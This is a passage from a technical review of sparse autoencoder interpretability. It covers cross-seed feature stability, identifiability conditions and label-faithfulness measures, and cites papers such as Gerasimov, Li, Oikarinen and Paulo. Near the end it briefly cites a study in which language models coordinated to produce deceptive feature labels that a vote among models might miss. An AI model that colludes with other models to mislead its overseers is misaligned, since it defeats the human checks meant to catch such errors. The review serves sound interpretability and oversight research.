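This subspace is large, with 450 to 500 dimensions compared with two for the clock's plane. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of a random direction's squared length, so a good deal of overlap is expected by chance. A second test is more convincing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions, then applied it to a different run, where it scored about as well as on the run it was trained on. They measured this with F1, which combines the share of flagged features that were unstable with the share of unstable features that were flagged. The classifier's F1 was 0.67 to 0.73 depending on the cut-off,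 while calling every feature unstable would score about 0.2.

Gerasimov and colleagues also generated activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, adding eight at a time. Eighty of the directions were in general position, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. Features matched to the 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the plane recurred more reliably than chance. Those 20 directions were used to generate the activations, so a feature can be real and still fail to reappear. They acknowledge that this shows a shared plane is enough to cause instability, not that it causes all the instability in GPT-2.

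### A dictionary made from recurring features

A team could combine recurring features from several runs into one dictionary, if those features carry most of the signal. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of independently trained SAEs, dropped near-duplicates (cosine similarity of at least 0.7), and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probability. After brief tuning on about 2 million tokens, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. A dictionary made from the least recurrent features did worse than an SAE trained from random weights for equally long.

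The pooled dictionary was competitive with a standard TopK SAE on SAEBench. Its average label score was 0.85, against 0.82 for the TopK SAE. It was slightly better at detecting a concept with a single feature, but slightly worse on two tests of removing a concept by ablating features.

The method avoids the trade-off between agreement and fit, but it requires training several SAEs to get one. During tuning, some of the selected features drifted towards directions that recur less often. Tuning only rewards reconstruction, so those directions must help with it to some extent. A team that publishes such a dictionary should say how it chose the features, because high agreement is partly a result of the selection.

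### Could the data single out one dictionary?

Unlike the clock example, where there is nothing for the runs to agree on, the synthetic test has 20 coplanar directions that the runs could have agreed on, but the SAEs missed them. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered these directions by clustering the SAEs' reconstruction errors, so the data did contain information about them. The clustering only worked because they knew how many directions to look for.

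A dictionary is identifiable if no other dictionary fits the data equally well at the same sparsity, apart from reordering and rescaling the same features. Part of this is the spark condition that Song and colleagues use, which guarantees that each activation has only one code. A dictionary's spark is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states that codes with $m$ active features are unique if the spark is greater than $2m$. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so the clock dictionary has a spark of 3 and the guarantee covers only one active feature at a time. The synthetic test had eight active directions, so it would have needed a spark above 16.

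This condition assumes that the dictionary is already known. Learning it from data takes stronger assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) requires, among other things, that each data point contains few features and that the features are nearly at right angles. When either fails, separating individual features becomes harder and can become impossible. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) examines a classical assumption called separability, under which every feature is active alone on at least one data point. Suppose there is also a point with no active features. A dictionary with one entry per true feature then meets the paper's optimality condition if, for every feature $k$,

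$$\sum_{j \neq k} (1 - \cos\theta_{kj})\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}{z_j^{\text{alone}}} \leq 1$$

Here $\theta_{kj}$ is the angle between features $k$ and $j$, $\mathbb{E}[z_j]$ is the average strength of feature $j$ over all the data, and $z_j^{\text{alone}}$ is its strength where it is active alone. If the features are at right angles and each has a fixed strength whenever it is active, the sum is the average number of other active features. The condition requires the sum to be at most one, but the GPT-2 dictionaries above had 64 active features per token. Like the theorem that Song and colleagues adapted, this condition is sufficient but not necessary, and ordinary language-model data are far from meeting it.

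According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that permit unique codes. The paper also suggests that the usual encoder, which is close to a single linear map, may be too simple to find the solutions the theory covers. Runs may therefore disagree for at least two reasons: the data may not determine the answer, or training may fail to find it.

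Agreement is also ambiguous, because runs that differ only in their seed share a loss, an encoder design and a dataset, and any bias from these will affect all of them. Feature absorption, for example, could give every run the same defective "starts with L" feature.

### Matched features that behave differently

A more basic limitation of reappearance probability is that it compares only decoder directions and ignores when the feature is active. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compares what matched features do in two vision models, DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, and SigLIP, which was trained on images with text. Both models divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector, much as a language model represents a token.

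Li ablated a feature by subtracting its contribution from every patch at one layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output, $\delta$. Li then did the same with the feature's one-to-one match in an SAE from another seed, which gave a second change $\delta'$. The output error, summed over 500 held-out images, is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

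A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which is the error when the second ablation changes the output in the same direction but half as much. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs, sampled 128 features from each and matched each feature to one in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

| Setting | Pairs that pass | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that pass |
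|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

Chance does not explain the passes. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and none of 4,608 passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. In a third control, with SAEs trained on random data with the same covariance, one pair in 5,120 passed. In the three settings, every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7, but at DINOv2 layer 6, two in five pairs above that threshold failed.

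To check the method, Li copied each SAE, kept every decoder direction and shuffled the encoders among the features. None of the 640 pairs passed, even though every pair had a decoder cosine of exactly 1.

The dictionaries at DINOv2 layer 6 had 552 active features per patch, while the half-size ones at layer 11 had 76. This difference in density could explain much of the range from 12% to 70%, so the range doesn't establish a difference between layers. The bound matters less, since doubling it to 0.5 raises the lowest share only from 12% to 16%.

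Running the later layers for every pair is slow, so Li also derived a cheaper comparison at the layer itself. A feature contributes its strength $z$ times its decoder direction $d$, and its match contributes $z'd'$. Because both directions have length one, the squared difference between the contributions, relative to the first, is

$$\frac{\sum \|z'd' - zd\|^2}{\sum z^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of strengths across all patches, and $r$ is the overall size of the second list divided by that of the first. Take two pairs with equal overall strength, so that $r = 1$:

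- With $c = 0.97$ and $\rho = 0.95$, the layer error is $2 - 2 \times 0.97 \times 0.95 \approx 0.16$, and the pair passes the 0.25 bound.
- With $c = 0.90$ and $\rho = 0.60$, it is $2 - 2 \times 0.90 \times 0.60 = 0.92$, and the pair fails badly, although a cosine of 0.90 would count as a clear match in any of the seed studies.

The formula also shows that a decoder cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, at $1 - c^2\rho^2$. Two features with a cosine of 0.7 therefore have a layer error of at least 0.51, even if they are active on the same patches. An error below 0.25 requires a cosine of at least 0.87.

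Li added the layer rule after scoring the main comparisons, but the rule held up on new images and on a second sample of features. On the first scoring images, it mispredicted 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. One of its errors persisted on a third set of images, for a pair with a layer error of 0.18 and an output error of 0.45. Small differences at a layer can grow on the way to the output, so the full test is still worth running for any feature someone intends to edit.

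Even if two runs' features span the same subspace, a weighted sum of several features from run B may not be able to replace one feature of run A. Li fitted such sums to the pairs that had failed the 0.7 threshold, and at most 11 pairs per setting then passed. The clock example shows why. At 4 a.m., run A has its midnight and 8 a.m. features active at equal strength, so removing midnight leaves a vector that points to 8 a.m. Run B has only its 4 a.m. feature active, so it can shrink that vector but can't turn it towards 8 a.m.

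### Can a proof replace the second run?

All these counts depend on a threshold, so a small shift in a feature near the threshold can change its status. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, looked for conditions that guarantee the status stays the same. They used artificial data with known features and counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary entry was within a fixed angle of it.

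Their certificate uses the triangle inequality. Suppose an entry in the first dictionary is at an angle $\alpha$ from the true feature, and the nearest entry in the second dictionary is at an angle $\beta$ from that first entry. The second entry is then at most $\alpha + \beta$ from the true feature. If $\alpha + \beta$ is within the limit, the second dictionary also recovers the feature.

The certificates gave no wrong verdict in any test, but they were no use on trained dictionaries. Tajfar and Tajfar trained SAEs with three seeds on mixtures of 384 known directions. At a cosine threshold of 0.927, or about 22°, they could not certify any feature as recovered across seeds, or even between two checkpoints of one run. Between checkpoints, the entries near a true feature typically moved by 21° or 22°, far more than the 3° to 4.5° between the typical feature and the threshold.

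At that threshold, 55% of the features were recovered by one seed and missed by another. This disagreement mostly reflects where the threshold is, rather than severe instability. The average best cosine with the true features was between 0.901 and 0.907 in all three runs, just below the cut-off. With a threshold of 0.8, each run recovered at least 97% of the features.

The certificates also have limited practical use because they require the second dictionary and the true features, and anyone who has both can check recovery directly. The proofs still need outside review. AI agents drafted them and a separate AI reviewer checked them, but a few points remain open. No mathematician besides the two authors has verified them.

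### Which claims seed agreement supports

For a single feature, agreement between runs supports a claim about the training recipe. Suppose the publishers of feature 4,117 train 20 more SAEs and find a match in 19. They can say that the recipe usually produces this direction, although with only 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a match is about 0.75 to nearly 1. If the layer errors are also low, they can add that the feature is active in the same places and to the same degree. None of this is evidence that the label "legal citations" is correct. If only one of the 20 SAEs has a match, they should stop treating the feature as a unit of the model, but they cannot conclude that the model has no representation of legal citations.

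For a group of unstable features, the claim has to be about the region they cover together. That region needs to be compared with random subspaces of the same dimension, preferably drawn with the covariance of the activations. Such a claim can justify an edit to the whole region. For example, removing the clock's entire plane deletes the time of day whichever run supplied the axes, but removing "midnight" is defined only in run A.

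For a whole dictionary, an agreement score measures how repeatable the training recipe is on average. It can't be used to rank two dictionaries without their explained variance and sparsity, and it doesn't show what both runs missed. It does carry some information about the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed. The conference abstract of their paper, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, calls cross-seed stability a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The collapse on random weights supports using it as a null check. Using it as a filter is a reasonable way to choose which features to study first, but discarding the rest would have lost the 20 real directions in the synthetic test.

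## Label faithfulness: does the label say when the feature is active?

A feature can recur in every training run and still have the wrong label. We can check a label by comparing two lists over a set of inputs, such as 10,000 passages of text. The activation vector $a$ holds the feature's strength on each passage, and the concept vector $c$ holds a 1 for each passage where the label's concept is present and a 0 for the rest. The label is faithful on the input side to the extent that the two lists agree. Steering tests are needed to check whether it also describes what the feature does to the model's output.

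Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that nearly all existing evaluations of single neurons and SAE features fit this scheme. The evaluations differ in the measure of agreement, the source of the concept vector, the choice of inputs and the size of each input (a token or a whole passage, for example). Anyone with the model and the SAE can recompute the activation vector, but the concept vector depends on a judgement, which for language models usually comes from another language model.

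### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated both the writing and the scoring of labels in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 was given passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and wrote a short label. It was then given the label and a set of passages without their activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, while the vast majority scored poorly.

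Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the labels with scores of at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it, put each one in a sentence, and recorded whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the label. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the text that fitted their labels, and 50% of the text that activated them fitted the labels. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The correlation between GPT-4's score and the audit result was −0.1. The narrow range of scores, from 0.8 to 1, weakens any correlation, but a score above 0.8 didn't guarantee a good label.

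The simulation score could miss an overly broad label because it used only ten passages per neuron, the five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The five strongest passages all contain "2000", so the mistake can show only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of that is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%. The label will therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about one of its two years.

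In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) tested labels with yes-or-no questions instead of predictions of activation strength. For example, one question could be whether a feature labeled "legal citations" is active on the passage "The court relied on Roe v. Wade, 410 U.S. 113".

- Detection is the label test that Karvonen and colleagues use in SAEBench: the scoring model judges from the label whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage.
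- In fuzzing, it receives the passage with some tokens marked and answers whether the marks are on the right ones. They might enclose "410 U.S. 113" in one copy and "The court relied" in another.

The score is the share of correct answers, or a related statistic, and guessing gives 0.5. If a feature is active on numbers in citations, the label "numbers" could score well in fuzzing, because it points to roughly the right tokens, but badly in detection, because most passages with numbers contain no citation. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both. With Llama 70B as the scorer and 100 passages per feature, they estimate that scoring 100,000 features costs about $590 for detection and $680 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation. They also had people rate 81 labels. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing scores, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59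 for detection.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues use a small example to show how a wrong label can get a perfect score. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, a second dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the first three, so its correct label is "pet". Their two basic measures are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{inputs with the neuron active and the concept present}}{\text{inputs with the neuron active}}$$

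$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{inputs with the neuron active and the concept present}}{\text{inputs with the concept present}}$$

Precision and recall are easy to reverse. Oikarinen and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron is active. Other papers treat the neuron as a detector for the concept, which swaps the two terms.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. The F1 column below can be calculated from the other figures.

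| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

"Animal" is too broad but has perfect recall, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have perfect precision. Only IoU and F1 score "pet" above the other labels.

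An atlas page mostly provides evidence about recall. The twenty highlighted passages for feature 4,117 all come from court judgments, so recall is high among the strongest activations. The page would look the same if the feature were inactive on most legal citations, making the label too broad, or weakly active on Bible verses, making it too narrow.

### Two tests for the measures themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests that any measure of agreement should pass. Both tests take a neuron with a correct concept vector and introduce errors into the vector.

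The missing-labels test changes each 1 in the vector to 0 with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes random 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, which imitates a label that is too broad. A measure passes if, in both tests, its score falls by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for more than 90% of neurons. This must hold for real neurons from vision and language models and for simulated neurons that match a concept exactly.

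Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, IoU and F1. Cosine similarity here compares the two lists, not two feature directions. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is drawn by varying the cut-off for counting a concept as present. The table shows the share of real neurons whose score fell for some of the 18 measures.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
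|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs only | 87.8% | 60.3% |

AUC is the probability that a random activating input has a higher concept value than a random non-activating one, with ties counted as half. Like accuracy, it barely penalizes an overly broad label when the feature is rare, as most features are. Suppose a feature is active on 50 of 100,000 passages, and its label covers those 50 and 50 others. Accuracy is 0.9995 and AUC is 0.99975, but precision is only 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

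Passing the tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on neurons whose correct label they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. They scored each measure on how consistently it ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect. Correlation came first with 0.88, followed by the other four measures that had passed the tests. Correlation computed only on random inputs and those with the strongest activations, as Bills and colleagues did, scored 0.66. Cosine similarity did well here, but adding a constant to every activation changes it a lot, so correlation is the safer choice.

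### The choice of test passages

The result of a detection test depends on which passages are sampled as well as on the measure. In the example above, each random non-activating passage has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing the part of the concept that the feature ignores. A sample of 100 such passages will usually contain none, so the label will look perfect by any measure, including F1. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the selection of non-activating examples needs more work.

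The remedy is to include passages chosen because they fit the label, as Huang and colleagues did when they built sentences around words from the concept. These sentences can be used to measure precision, but they are little use for measuring recall, which requires ordinary text that activates the feature. Evaluations that use only generated sentences also count all other text as free of the concept, although some of it isn't. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore suggest measuring precision on generated text and recall on existing text, then combining the two into an F1 score.

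If a team uses only the strongest activations to both write and score a label, it can't see which weaker activations the label misses. Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing examples for the label-writing model on more than 500 features. Labels based only on the strongest activations were concise and rarely fitted non-activating passages, but they missed many weaker activations. Labels based on the whole range covered more activations but were sometimes too vague to be useful. The difference appeared only because the scoring sample included ten passages from each tenth of the activation range.

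Testing a label on the examples used to write it is a related mistake. Suppose feature 4,117 is labeled "US court citations" because the passages used to write the label all happened to come from American courts. The label fits them all, but testing it on new passages might show that the feature is just as active on British statutes. Oikarinen and colleagues say that the examples used to write a label should not overlap with those used to test it.

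### Feature absorption

Sometimes no short label is right, because the SAE has divided the concept arbitrarily. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries for features that track a word's first letter. In one dictionary, feature 6510 appears to track words that start with S, and it detects them with an F1 of 0.81. But it does not activate on the word "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

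Chanin and colleagues prompted the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated the active features to see which one carried the first-letter information. Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. They then removed the part of feature 1085 that points along the "starts with S" direction, which they had found with a separate linear classifier, and ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. Feature 1085 had absorbed the first-letter information for this one word.

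The sparsity penalty encourages such exceptions. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction $s$ and the word "short" by a direction $w$, both of length one and at right angles. The word "short" always starts with S, so $w$ never appears without $s$. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features active on this word, each at a strength of 1, so its L1 penalty is proportional to 2. If the second feature's decoder direction is $(s + w)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, that feature alone reconstructs the same activation with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training favours a "starts with S" feature that stays off on "short".

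Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known directions. The SAE learned all four correctly when they occurred independently. But when a specific concept occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE's feature for the general concept switched off whenever the specific one was present. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and no choice of dictionary size or sparsity removed it.

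Ordinary label scores can easily miss absorption. Every strong activation of feature 6510 may be on a word that starts with S, so recall can be high. Absorption lowers precision (which Chanin and colleagues call recall, because they treat the feature as the detector), but the score only reflects this if the test includes the exceptions. A test with 20 random S-words would probably not include "short". This matters most when someone wants to use a feature as an alarm for something like deceptive behaviour, because the feature could fail to activate in cases that nobody thought to test.

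### How stable the scores are

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much a feature's label score changes when the feature stays the same and an arbitrary part of the procedure changes. They used up to 267 features per condition from SAEs on two open models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B. Their main statistic, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score and about 0 if the scores are noise. In each cell below, the first figure is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

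| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores depended more on the choice of passages than on which model wrote the labels. On a new draw of passages from the same corpus, the ten highest-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. Yet the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four quite different corpora. A dictionary's average label score can therefore be repeatable even if the score on a single atlas page is not.

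Some of this instability is sampling error. If feature 4,117's true detection accuracy is 0.86, a test with 200 passages has a standard error of about 0.025, and one with 20 passages has a standard error of about 0.08. A larger sample would reduce that error, but sampling error doesn't explain why fuzzing scores changed so much when only the label's wording changed. That result fits poorly with Paulo and colleagues' finding that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings. The two teams used different models, passages and scorers, and neither tested both stability under rewording and agreement with human ratings on the same features. Until someone does, a fuzzing score on its own is weak evidence. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that how similarly two labels were worded did not predict whether their scores would agree.

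### Language models that grade their own labels

In most of these methods, a language model writes the label and a language model, often the same one, supplies the concept vector. The activation vector comes from the network under study, so the check isn't completely circular, and a fluent label unrelated to the feature will usually score badly whichever model grades it. But the same error can occur in both labeling and grading. Suppose feature 4,117 responds to any reference in brackets, the labeling model writes "legal citations", and the grading model also counts any bracketed reference as a legal citation. The label will get a high score but still mislead a human reader about the feature.

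A check that depends less on a grader is to write new text from the label and measure whether it activates the feature. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to train a model that writes labels. The model proposes several labels for a feature, a second model writes texts that fit each label, and the label's score is the feature's highest activation on those texts. Neuronpedia labeled one feature in Gemma 2 9B "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a text about HTML written from that label gave an activation of 0. The trained model's label named the programming language Dart, and a text about Dart gave an activation of 135.5.

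He and colleagues also report how reliably texts written from a label activate the feature. At two layers of Gemma 2 9B, the default Neuronpedia labels scored 21% and 28%, and labels from the trained model scored 46% and 55%. The training score takes the highest activation, so one success is enough for a high score, and a label that describes a single narrow trigger can beat a correct label for the whole concept. The texts also depend on how a language model interprets the label.

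### Consensus among models

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is an interactive tool for diagnosing labels. It uses agreement between several models as a substitute for the missing ground truth and leaves the final judgment to people. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each write a label for every feature. Each label then gets a detection score, a fuzzing score and an embedding score. The embedding score compares the label with passages by the similarity of their vector representations and needs no grading model.

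The tool also computes a consensus score for the three labels. It splits each label into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and gives each phrase a weight of one divided by the number of phrases in its label. A group's total weight counts fully if all three models contributed to it, half if two did, and not at all if only one did. The tool then adds up the groups' weights and divides by three. Suppose one model writes "legal citations; court names", another "legal citations", and the third "legal citations; numbers in brackets". The shared group has a weight of 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2 and the other two phrases add nothing, so the score is 2/3.

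Users then sort the features into five categories, in three stages.

| Category | Meaning | Likely source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept along an arbitrary boundary | SAE |
| Well-explained | The labels match the pattern in the examples | None |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | Label-writing model |
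| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | Label-writing model |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | SAE |

The first stage compares pairs of features, because examining them one at a time doesn't reveal incoherent splitting. One expert found two accurately labeled features, one for words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except "state", and another for "state".

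In the case study, three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours on a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 16,384 features. By hand, they assigned final categories to 88, 85 and 106 features, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest. All three ended up with 45% to 51% of the features classed as well-explained and 43% to 46% as noisy.

Those shares depend mostly on the classifier, which wasn't very accurate. Kim and colleagues scored the results against a reference set of 233 features, using the average F1 over the five categories. The experts' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. Combining all three experts gave 0.62, mainly because every feature in the reference set then had at least one human decision. Accuracy on the whole dictionary may be higher, since the tool deliberately showed the experts ambiguous features and the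 reference set therefore over-represents difficult ones. The reference answers also aren't independent ground truth, because Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors produced them, and the author consulted the model's reasons before settling each answer.

A rule that used only the tool's automatic scores put 58% of the noisy features in the well-explained category. The experts' results, including the classifier's, correctly identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features. By this reference, the automatic scores were a poor guide to whether a feature had any coherent pattern.

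Agreement between three label-writing models rules out some errors. If each model independently makes a mistake 20% of the time, all three make it together in only 0.8% of cases ($0.2^3$). But if the mistake has a common cause, such as similar training data or unrepresentative example passages, all three can make it together 20% of the time, and a unanimous label is no more reliable than a single one. The three scores in DECODE aren't independent either, since Llama produced two of them and graded its own labels as well as the others. Kim and colleagues also cite a study in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels, which a vote among models might not expose.

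People can pick up the same errors. One expert read the consensus phrases before looking at the examples and later reversed three decisions, while the two who looked at the examples first did not have this problem. Disagreement between models is a good reason to inspect a feature, but a label can't be shown to be true just because the models agree on it. For feature 4,117, three models might all write "legal citations" because they saw only court judgments. Running a few Bible verses through the model and the SAE would show whether they were wrong. One expert asked for a way to enter new text like this and see whether the feature is active.

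## Does the label say what the feature does?

A label that passes every test on inputs may still be wrong about what the feature does. A label is faithful on the output side if changing the feature's strength changes the model's output in the way the label suggests. Suppose the label "legal citations" passes every input test for feature 4,117, including the test that Bible verses leave the feature inactive. If amplifying the feature only fills the text with closing brackets, the label doesn't describe its effect on the output.

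### Active on one thing, promoting another

A feature's encoder and decoder directions need not have the same meaning. Because a language model predicts the next token, a feature can easily be active in one kind of context and promote the tokens that tend to follow it.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two topics, but a label based only on activating passages would leave out war. *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, a LessWrong post, reviews explanations of 50 features and counts 19 failures. In seven of these, the explanation missed that the feature seemed best described by its effect on the output.

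What a label needs to describe depends on how the feature will be used. Someone who only reads the feature, for example as an alarm, needs to know when it is active, while someone who edits the model needs to know how the feature affects the model's behavior. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* describes a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that would suit only the first use. It separates things the model knows about from things it doesn't with an AUC of 0.814, but steering it had no effect on whether the model refused to answer at the right times. An explanation of how the model reaches an answer has to cover both what activates the feature and what effect that has.

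### Amplify the feature and let a judge choose

To test a label against the model's outputs, Gur-Arieh and colleagues clamp the feature, which means fixing its strength at a high value on every token. The model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens at each of four levels of amplification, which produces 12 short texts. They produce two more sets of 12 by amplifying two random features. GPT-4o mini receives the label and the three sets, and picks the set that fits the label best. The label passes if GPT-4o mini picks the set produced by amplifying the labelled feature, so guessing gives a pass rate of one third.

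A strength that barely affects the text for one feature can ruin it for another. The team therefore sets the levels so that every feature shifts the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. They measure this shift with KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another.

They compared three ways to write a label. The usual one starts from the passages that activate the feature most strongly. The second, VocabProj, needs no passages. It multiplies the feature's decoder direction $v$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token:

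$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before this step. A language model then writes a label from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores in $w$. The third method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and writes the label from the tokens whose scores change most.

The sample included 4,160 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small. For features in Gemma's residual stream, labels from activating passages passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange (all ±2.2 points). These rates overstate how many labels fit, because the judge can guess correctly when a label doesn't fit. If the judge is always right when a label fits and guesses otherwise, a pass rate of 49.2% implies that about 24% of the labels fit, and 56.5% implies about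 35%.

The order reversed on the input test. A label passed this test if five sentences written to fit it activated the feature more, on average, than five neutral sentences. For 2,560 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of the labels from activating passages passed, compared with 71.2% of those from VocabProj. Labels that combined all three sources generally did best on both tests.

Part of the output-based labels' advantage comes from the test itself, which amplifies the same direction that supplied the tokens for the label. A label that is only roughly right can also pass, because two random features usually concern unrelated subjects. For feature 4,117, using features for court names and statute numbers instead would make the test harder.

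Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 Gemma Scope features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was a broader version of the input label, and for another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

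Output-based labels can also help find inputs that activate features that seem to have none. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and wrote prompts from the tokens and labels that the two output methods produced. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in the feedforward layers. Most of these activations came from an unusual input, a single token after the marker that opens a text. The result shows that whether a feature counts as dead depends on the text used to test it, but it doesn't show that these features matter in ordinary text.

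### Telling a bad label from a bad feature

A low score can mean that someone described a good feature badly or that the feature has no single meaning. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures to tell these cases apart.

- Clarity measures whether text written from the label activates the feature more than random text does. The score is $|2 \times \text{AUC} - 1|$, so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none.
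- Responsiveness is the same statistic for existing text, which a language model sorts by whether the concept is present.
- Purity is the average precision on that sorted text. It falls when unrelated text also activates the feature strongly.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's strength makes the model write about the concept.

One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the passages that activate the feature do mention belts. Clarity is low because a language model prompted to write about belts will write about clothing. A better label would fix this. Another feature's label captures its main concept, but purity is low because other concepts also activate the feature. This suggests that the feature is polysemantic, and no short label will give it a single meaning.

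For faithfulness, the team multiplies the feature's highest observed activation by several factors and lets the model continue random texts. With $R$ for the share of continuations that contain the concept at each factor, and $R_0$ for the share when the feature is set to zero,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(\max(R) - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If 2% of continuations contain a legal citation when feature 4,117 is set to zero and 30% do at the best factor, the score is 0.28 / 0.98, or about 0.29. Taking the best of several factors raises the score slightly, because one of them will look better than zero by chance. The measure also misses features that suppress a concept.

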